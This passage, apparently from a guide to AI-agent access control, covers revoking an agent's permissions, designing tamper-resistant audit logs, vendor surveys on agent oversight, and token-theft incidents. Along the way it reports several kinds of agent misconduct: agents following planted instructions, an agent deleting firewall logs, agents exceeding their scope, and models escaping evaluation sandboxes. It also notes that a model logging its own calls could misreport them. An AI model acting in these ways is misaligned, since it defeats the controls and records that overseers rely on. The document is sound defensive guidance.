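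According to Lane's summary of the essay, withdrawing a permission has four parts: someone decides to withdraw it, the systems that enforce it receive that decision, they start refusing calls, and someone stops or contains the work those systems have already accepted. An authorisation server that reports success has usually completed only the first part. Under the OAuth standard for cancelling tokens, the server returns the same response even for a token that never existed.

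In the accounts office, an administrator could proceed in this order:

1. Block the agent at the gateway, which stops new calls that pass through it.
2. Tell the authorisation server to issue no more tokens to the agent or its sub-agents, and cancel the existing ones where possible.
3. Remove the role and end the agent's sessions.
4. Cancel its scheduled jobs and put a hold on the payments it has prepared.
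5. Look for accounts, keys or permissions that it created for others.

The gateway comes first because it is quickest, but a call that bypasses it would still succeed until the later steps are complete. Some effects, such as a sent email, are permanent. An office worried about this could have the mail server hold an agent's outgoing messages for ten minutes.

Piszczek recommends testing the whole process. A tester gives an agent a credential, uses it through every route, withdraws it, and keeps sending requests until each route refuses them. The time for the slowest route is what matters, since an attacker needs only one. A system can refuse calls on 99% of its routes within a second and still fail if a remaining route leads to payments. The tester then repeats the test with a fault, such as a lost notification or a server that has just restarted.

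### What a log has to record

After stopping the agent, the office must find out what it did. A log entry reading "accounts-agent called `create_payment`" shows that a payment exists, but not who wanted it or why the system allowed it. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) recommends recording the person, the agent and the running program separately for every access decision, and never merging them into one shared account.

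A fuller entry for a payment that Daniel requested, after he had become a Payment Preparer, might contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 on 3 November |
| Person | Daniel |
| Agent and running copy | Payments agent, copy 7 |
| Task | Pay Northgate's invoice 1042 |
| Active role | Payment Preparer |
| Call | `create_payment`, $480, to Northgate's account ending 3310 |
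| Decision | Allowed |
| Reason | The role includes the tool, and the payment met all three conditions in version 18 of the policy |
| Result | Payment 5571 added to Maria's queue |

Recording the person and the agent in separate fields lets an investigator tell whether Daniel asked for the payment or the agent acted on a hidden instruction during a task he had started. The task field helps because a payment to an unknown company would not match "Pay Northgate's invoice 1042". The number of the running copy lets the office check whether one copy misbehaved or all ten did.

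The entry has to include the role and the policy version because both can change. The standard's `SessionRoles` function returns the roles that are active in a session now, not those that were active earlier. If the office later lowers its payment limit, an investigator needs to know which limit applied when the system allowed the call. When one agent passes work to another, each entry also needs to identify the call that led to it, so that an investigator can trace the chain back to a person.

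The log should include refused calls too. Twenty refused attempts to call `edit_bank_details` in an hour do no damage, but they suggest that somebody has planted an instruction where the agent will read it. Logging refused calls also makes it possible to count how many were refused wrongly.

NIST's final guidelines say that systems must never write tokens, or personal data inside them, to logs, since anyone who could read the log could then use the tokens. The office can instead record a token's identification number, which is enough to connect the calls made with that token. Call arguments can also be sensitive. For an email, the log might hold the recipient and a reference to a protected copy of the text.

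NIST's draft also requires tamper-resistant logs. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, the patching agent deleted firewall records at an employee's request, which shows why an agent should have no permission to change its own log. The gateway or the tool server should write the entries, because a model logging its own calls could omit or misdescribe one.

The office can test its log in an ordinary week by picking a payment and asking someone who was not involved to find out who requested it, which agent prepared it and why the system allowed it. If this takes days, investigating a real incident will take at least as long.

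### Surveys of current practice

Several surveys in 2026 suggest that many organisations could not pass such a test. In the most widely reported one, Illumio questioned 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI make decisions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

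The 70% figure means that organisations have handed over some decisions to agents, which may still need approval for others. The 49% figure depends on the strict wording of the question. When the survey asked more generally whether organisations could see how AI systems access data and other systems, 84% said they could. The difference suggests that many organisations can see which systems an agent connects to but can't reconstruct everything it did there.

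In the same survey, 76% of respondents reported at least one security problem or warning sign involving AI in the past year. About a quarter had seen AI connect to a system without security approval, and similar numbers had seen it access data it shouldn't have or start an action nobody had approved. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet when respondents chose their two main controls, explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by only a quarter. Instructions and constraints built into the AI itself ranked near the top, although they protect much less well than a check outside the model.

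Illumio sells products that restrict connections between computer systems, so it benefits if companies worry about excessive access. That is a reason to be cautious about how it framed the questions, but not to dismiss the answers. A survey for another security vendor had similar results. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees for Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents. Cequence reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

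If the same people answered both questions, at least 61% (94 minus 33) were confident about access that they had not limited to what the agents needed. Even in a representative sample of 202 people, chance alone could shift the 33% figure by six or seven percentage points, but that would not close the gap. TechInformed reports that 65% of the respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, including 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it had one.

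Pogorelec (2026) reports that a third vendor, Palo Alto Networks, found that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace what their agents did. All these figures come from managers describing their own organisations. A manager may not know about every agent or every failure, so the surveys are better evidence of what managers believe than of how often agents exceed their authority.

### Incidents and the permissions behind them

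For each incident, an investigator can compare the access the attacker or agent used with the access the work required. If the access used was much broader, a narrower role might have reduced the harm.

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI sales chat agent made by Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts with Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The attackers used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations, then searched it for passwords and keys. MeriTalk describes the tokens' access as broad and rarely reviewed. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation and CISA issued a joint warning in September.

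A sales chat agent presumably needs to find the record of the person it is talking to and save a new enquiry. Suppose a customer had given Drift a role with two tools, one to look up a single contact by email address and one to add an enquiry. A thief with that token would have had to guess email addresses one at a time, and could not have copied the customer's other records. The role would not have prevented the theft of the token, and each of the other organisations would have needed to set up a similar role to get the same protection.

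Other measures, such as tying the tokens to keys and making them expire quickly, would have addressed the theft itself. A review comparing the access granted with the access used might have revealed the excess beforehand. NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity notes that long-lived keys and tokens are notorious for granting too much access.

Roles would have made much less difference in two earlier attacks that led to NIST's token guidelines. Neither involved an AI agent, but agents rely on the same kind of tokens. In one, discovered in December 2020, intruders entered organisations through SolarWinds software. According to NIST's draft, they took over administrator accounts with access to the sign-in system and obtained the certificates used to confirm users' identities. These let them forge statements that a user had signed in, bypassing the usual second login check.

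Very few accounts need access to those certificates. Narrower administrator roles would have left the intruders fewer useful accounts to attack, so RBAC might have helped at that stage. But once they could forge statements, they could pose as a user who already had whatever role they wanted. A role check would have approved their requests, because it relies on the sign-in system to identify the requester.

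In the other attack, foreign intruders used a stolen key to forge tokens and read government email, taking more than 60,000 messages from one agency. The key was meant only for signing consumers' tokens, but faulty checks let it work for business and government accounts too. The email system needed to reject tokens signed with the wrong key. A better role would not have helped, because the key's intended access was already narrow.

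Agents can also misuse their access without an outside attacker. According to Bhushan, the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that agents it was testing had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agents were able to do more than people intended to authorize. Narrower permissions are the natural remedy if someone can specify in advance what the task requires.

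Bhushan contrasts this with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. The example is OpenAI's account, published in August 2026, of models that got around their isolation during research evaluations and reached other companies' systems. A role cannot limit an agent that has found a way past the enforcement point or obtained a more powerful credential. Keeping credentials out of the model's reach would remove one route, but the isolation also has to work.

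The distinction helps an office decide what to change after an incident. If the matching agent uses a permission from the Correspondent role to email supplier records to a stranger, the office should first ask why the agent had that role. It can then use `AssignedUsers` to find every other account with the role and check whether each one needs it. If the agent had no such permission, changing its roles will not help, and the office has to find the check that failed.
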